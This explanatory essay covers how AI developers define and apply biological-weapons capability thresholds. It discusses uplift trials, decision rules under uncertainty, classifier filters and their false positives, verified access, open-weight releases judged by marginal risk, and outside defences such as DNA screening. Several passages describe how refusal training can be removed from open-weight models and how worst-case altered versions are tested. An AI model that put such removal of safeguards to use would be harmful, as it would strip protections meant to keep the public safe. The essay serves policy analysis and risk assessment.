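AI developers define their biological thresholds by a whole outcome, such as a novice making a weapon, but each of their tests covers only part of that outcome. They therefore have to judge whether help with some stages amounts to the outcome. Since May 2025, Anthropic has added protections to its most capable models because it can't rule this out. When OpenAI and Reflection AI released open-weight models, they relied more on the argument that their models added little to what people could already download.

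### What the thresholds ask

A model reaches OpenAI's main threshold, "High", in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that allows them to create known biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Partial help can meet this definition, but only if it makes the difference between novices failing and succeeding. Help with a single stage is enough if that is where the novices would otherwise have failed. No planning trial or benchmark measures whether help makes this difference, so a model can score well on them and still not meet the definition, because it writes good plans but leaves novices stuck in the laboratory.

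Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and to deploy them. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. CB-2 is a threshold for partial help because the team already has the money and general skills and lacks only rare expertise.

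In the Amazon-led trial, Gupta and colleagues tried to make thresholds like these testable. For biology, they counted people as non-experts if they had passed at least one college course in a relevant life science but had not finished a degree in one. A biology graduate, whom Anthropic's CB-1 covers, would be too expert to take part. The plans had to aim at 100 or more casualties, and the trial compared AI help with an ordinary search engine.

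Reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. But the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. A developer that asked whether its model gives expert-level instructions could conclude that the model had crossed a line in biology, and could reach the opposite conclusion by asking whether the model improves on a search engine.

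### Proving danger and failing to rule it out

Developers also need a rule for applying a threshold when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a hypothetical developer will add protections if AI at least doubles a beginner's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The Active Site trial's estimate was 1.42 times, which is below that threshold, but the 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes it.

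Two developers who agree about the evidence and about how much uplift is too much can still make different decisions, because the interval includes values both far below two and above it. A developer that adds protections unless a trial has ruled out danger would have to add them here, while one that adds them only when a trial has shown danger would do nothing.

| Estimated effect of AI | Protect only if danger is shown | Protect unless danger is ruled out |
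|---|---|---|
| 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), from the Active Site trial | No | Yes |
| 1.42 (1.1 to 1.8), from an imaginary larger trial | No | No |
| 3.0 (2.3 to 3.9), from another imaginary trial | Yes | Yes |

The rule for when protections apply also affects the size of the trials companies run. If protections are required only once danger is proven, a company that wants to avoid them has a reason to run small trials, which rarely prove anything. If protections apply until the company rules out danger, it has a reason to run large trials.

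Anthropic followed the second rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The gain measured in its planning trial was below the limit it had set, but not far enough below to be reassuring. In November 2026, by contrast, Reflection AI concluded from its trial of 20 people that Beam gives novices no material help. Under Anthropic's rule, a trial that small would have been a reason for protections.

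The case for the second rule is that the two possible mistakes differ so much in cost. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm that protections would then prevent, and C the cost of the protections, they are worth having when

p × H > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ H. If the harm would be a thousand times the cost, protections are worthwhile even when the chance that the model is dangerous is only 0.2%. Nobody knows the real values, though, and C includes the medical research that the protections slow down.

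A weakness of the second rule is that a capable model can almost never pass. Small effects are very hard to rule out, so a developer that fails to rule them out for one model will probably fail for every later one. Anthropic states in the summary of its September card that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it writes that it is hard to be fully confident, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. The company also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff, but it means outsiders can no longer learn much from the CB-1 rating about how dangerous a model is.

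According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out from their tests that the models would meaningfully help novices. Google DeepMind also has an alert level below its threshold so that it can start preparing before a model reaches the threshold. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

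### Where the latest models stand

Anthropic's wording has become firmer since May 2025, when it said only that it could not rule out significant help to a malicious actor. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) states that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help such a person, with abilities they could not find anywhere else.

The harder judgement is now about the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic determined in September that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it, because the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. But Anthropic was unsure of that rating, so it still applied wider biological safeguards, including limits on research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

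Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not reach CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes some of the results. Graders estimated that people who wrote reports with the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce them without it, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

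Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed it. This is a fair criticism. A threshold that depends on an overall judgement is flexible, which helps when tests go out of date, but outsiders can't check whether the company applied it consistently. The researchers who reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 also noted that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its changes.

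OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in 2025, with ChatGPT Agent. The next level, Critical, covers models that could help experts create highly dangerous new threats or could do the whole job without a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical in biology. GPT-6 Astra, in September, was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical in any field, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives cybersecurity as the reason.

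### What the filters cost biologists

The main protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic has also added rewards for people who report weaknesses, a team that looks for misuse, plans to respond quickly when someone gets past the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible".

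Such measures protect the public only where a company applies them. For about eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover traffic from its contractors. The company disclosed this gap in its August risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it.

Filters also block a lot of legitimate work. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. The company knew this would frustrate biologists, but thought that refining the filter first would delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the filter and cut these diversions by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly get through, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design are still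 diverted. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

More careful design can reduce this problem but not remove it, because so much research is dual-use. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

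The problem is worse because malicious users are rare. Suppose one biology request in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter catches 99% of such requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would probably catch the dangerous one but also block about 10,000 harmless ones. Reducing the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one.

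Companies have started to check who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biological safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for the company's specialised life-science model.

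Verified access lets established laboratories work with fewer interruptions. It will probably be less useful to students, small companies and scientists in countries where a developer can't easily confirm an institution's identity. An affiliation doesn't prove good intent, since the people in Anthropic's five misuse cases were working scientists. Still, Anthropic concluded from those cases that it would need information about accounts and institutions to protect this kind of content (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

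### Open-weight models

These protections depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the developer can't monitor how people use their copies or close anyone's account. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but it can't stop people from removing that training.

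Tests of the version a company plans to release can be misleading. Developers of open-weight models had often reported how reliably their models refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence of what a determined group could do after altering a model. In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI studied the most dangerous version that a skilled and well-funded group might produce.

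Wallace and colleagues found that even this version was less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in biology. It usually outperformed the other open-weight models they tested, but not by much. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing it. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

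The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not prepare worst-case versions of the other companies' models, which they acknowledge would be more capable than the tests showed. But even before any alteration, gpt-oss did significantly better than its competitors on one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. A small average difference could still matter if it came at a step that limits the whole process.

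Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company could do so little after publication. Being unable to correct a mistake is usually a reason to be stricter, but they reason that if people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody. That is true only if the two models are equally capable and a mistake about this would be small.

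### Marginal risk and the Beam release

*Marginal risk* is the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. Reflection AI used this idea in November 2026 when it decided to release Beam. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning the model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders, or widen the threat, compared with similar open-weight models.

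Reflection AI compared Beam with twelve such models. Beam ranked eighth of the thirteen on tests of molecular biology and of advanced biological reasoning, but higher on the virology and pathogen tests. It refused about 65% of the high-risk requests in a refusal test, while ten of the other models refused 36% or less. This higher refusal rate is an advantage with ordinary users but gives much less protection against someone willing to alter the model.

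Reflection AI also considered barriers outside the model, such as the practical difficulty of misuse. So the argument that partial capability isn't enough has already influenced its decision to release Beam. If a future version or another tool removes one of those barriers, the company can't reconsider that release.

Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for a company that controls only its own release. If Reflection AI had withheld Beam, a malicious user could have downloaded one of the other twelve instead. Safety would have improved little, while the public would have lost a useful model and researchers would have had one fewer to examine.

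The trouble is that every company can make the same argument. Suppose each new open-weight model gives 5% more help than the best one before it, and companies regard anything under 10% as immaterial. Each release passes. After 15 releases, the total help has doubled:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1

Each model release makes the next one easier to justify. In 2025 OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss partly by arguing that it added little to models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. In 2026 Reflection AI compared its model Beam with twelve others, including the larger gpt-oss model, to show that Beam added little. Removing gpt-oss from that comparison would probably not have changed the result, because stronger models had also come out in the meantime.

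Companies can also use each other's releases to justify their own, even without any gradual increase. If two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its release will make no difference because the other model will be available anyway. But neither model would be available if both companies held back. The marginal risk of each release can therefore be close to zero even when the two releases together add a large risk.

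Measuring against a fixed baseline year, as some developers already do, would reveal the gradual increase. Another remedy is an absolute limit above which a company would not publish a model's weights, whatever its competitors had done. OpenAI's 2025 decision partly applied such a limit, because the company compared its worst-case version with o3, a model below High, as well as with other open-weight models. Reflection AI's definition of "Limited" refers only to comparable open-weight models, so a very dangerous model could receive that rating if similar ones were already available.

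If competitors ignore an absolute limit, especially competitors in other countries, a company that keeps to it would lose users without making much difference to what an attacker could download. This is a good reason for governments to agree on a limit, but a weaker reason for each company to consider only the small risk its own model adds.

### Obstacles multiply too

The arithmetic that makes partial help dangerous also makes partial defences valuable. In the imaginary three-stage project with a 1% chance of success, AI that tripled the chance at stage 2 raised the overall chance to 3%. An obstacle that stops two-thirds of the people who would have got through stage 3 brings it back to 1%:

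0.5 × 0.3 × 0.067 ≈ 0.01

Safeguards can target a different stage from the one where AI helps. Governments can respond to better AI planning by making materials harder to misuse, even if they can do nothing about the planning.

Defenders also have an advantage at the easy stages. People already succeed at stage 1 half the time, so AI can at most double their chance of success there, but an obstacle can reduce that chance by any factor. An obstacle that cut it from 50% to 5% would cut the chance of completing the project to a tenth of what it was.

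Two of the complications in estimating attackers' chances also apply to defences. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, closing one reduces the chance of getting through from 19% to 10%. Obstacles may also stop the same people. Three obstacles that each stop half of all attempts would let one in eight through if they worked independently. But if the half who pass the first are skilled enough to pass the others, the second and third add nothing. Obstacles that require different things of an attacker are therefore better than several versions of one check.

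Some protections reduce other parts of the risk. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, and preparation for outbreaks reduces the harm per success. Halving the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success would cut the expected harm to an eighth.

### Laws and protections outside the models

Protections that don't depend on the AI system matter most for open-weight models, because they still apply after someone has removed a model's safeguards.

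**Review of AI models.** In the United States, AI companies voluntarily consult federal officials about the risks of new models. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review models and set safety standards instead. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for "high-end national security risks". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do this work. Under agreements with developers, it already tests some models before release.

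California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce them. Neither law sets a specific level of biological help that a model must not reach, so companies still write those thresholds themselves, which makes the wording important.

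Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a legitimate laboratory. This makes dangerous DNA harder to acquire, however good the customer's plan is. Experts surveyed by Williams, Righetti and colleagues thought that mandatory screening, together with closed and well-protected AI models, would remove most of the added risk from AI. Now that capable open-weight models are widely available, more of that protection would have to come from screening.

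The legal duty to screen has been narrower than the experts imagined. A 2024 US framework made screening a condition of federal research funding rather than a general duty on sellers, and a May 2025 presidential order directed officials to revise or replace it. In its AI Action Plan later that year, the government promised stronger screening, which Anthropic welcomed. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would add screening duties to European law.

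For researchers, the main burdens are delay and paperwork. Most orders that a check flags will be harmless because nearly all customers are legitimate. Most requests that an AI filter blocks are harmless for the same reason. An expert then has to review the flagged orders, and a large company can spread that expense over many orders more easily than a small one can. A common legal standard would stop careful sellers from losing business to careless ones.

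**Export controls.** Many governments require a licence to export certain organisms and equipment that have both civilian and military uses. The Australia Group, an informal club of more than 40 countries and the European Union, agrees on common lists of what to control, which its members enforce through their own laws. The controls mainly hinder states and organised programmes, partly by leaving them with the mismatched equipment that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. The controls can also slow ordinary research, particularly for laboratories in poorer countries that import most of their equipment.

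The Biological Weapons Convention requires member states to renounce biological weapons and to prevent anyone under their control from developing or acquiring them. A 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution obliges all countries to have laws against non-state groups doing so. Together they give the police grounds to act long before an attack. However, the convention has no inspection system. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that visits would expose companies' trade secrets. Any new system would have to manage the same risk, and would be better at detecting large facilities than a few people using a chatbot.

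Public-health preparedness reduces the harm from an outbreak through disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment and rapid vaccine production. These measures don't require anyone to identify the attacker or predict which AI system the attacker will use, and they work equally well against natural diseases and laboratory accidents. Unlike filters or licences, they don't restrict legitimate research, and preparedness spending often funds more of it.

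It does cost governments money every year, including the many years when nothing happens. The International Health Regulations already require nearly all countries to detect and report serious outbreaks. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization also adopted a pandemic agreement, but countries could not sign it until members agreed on how to share pathogen samples and the vaccines and other benefits that come from them.
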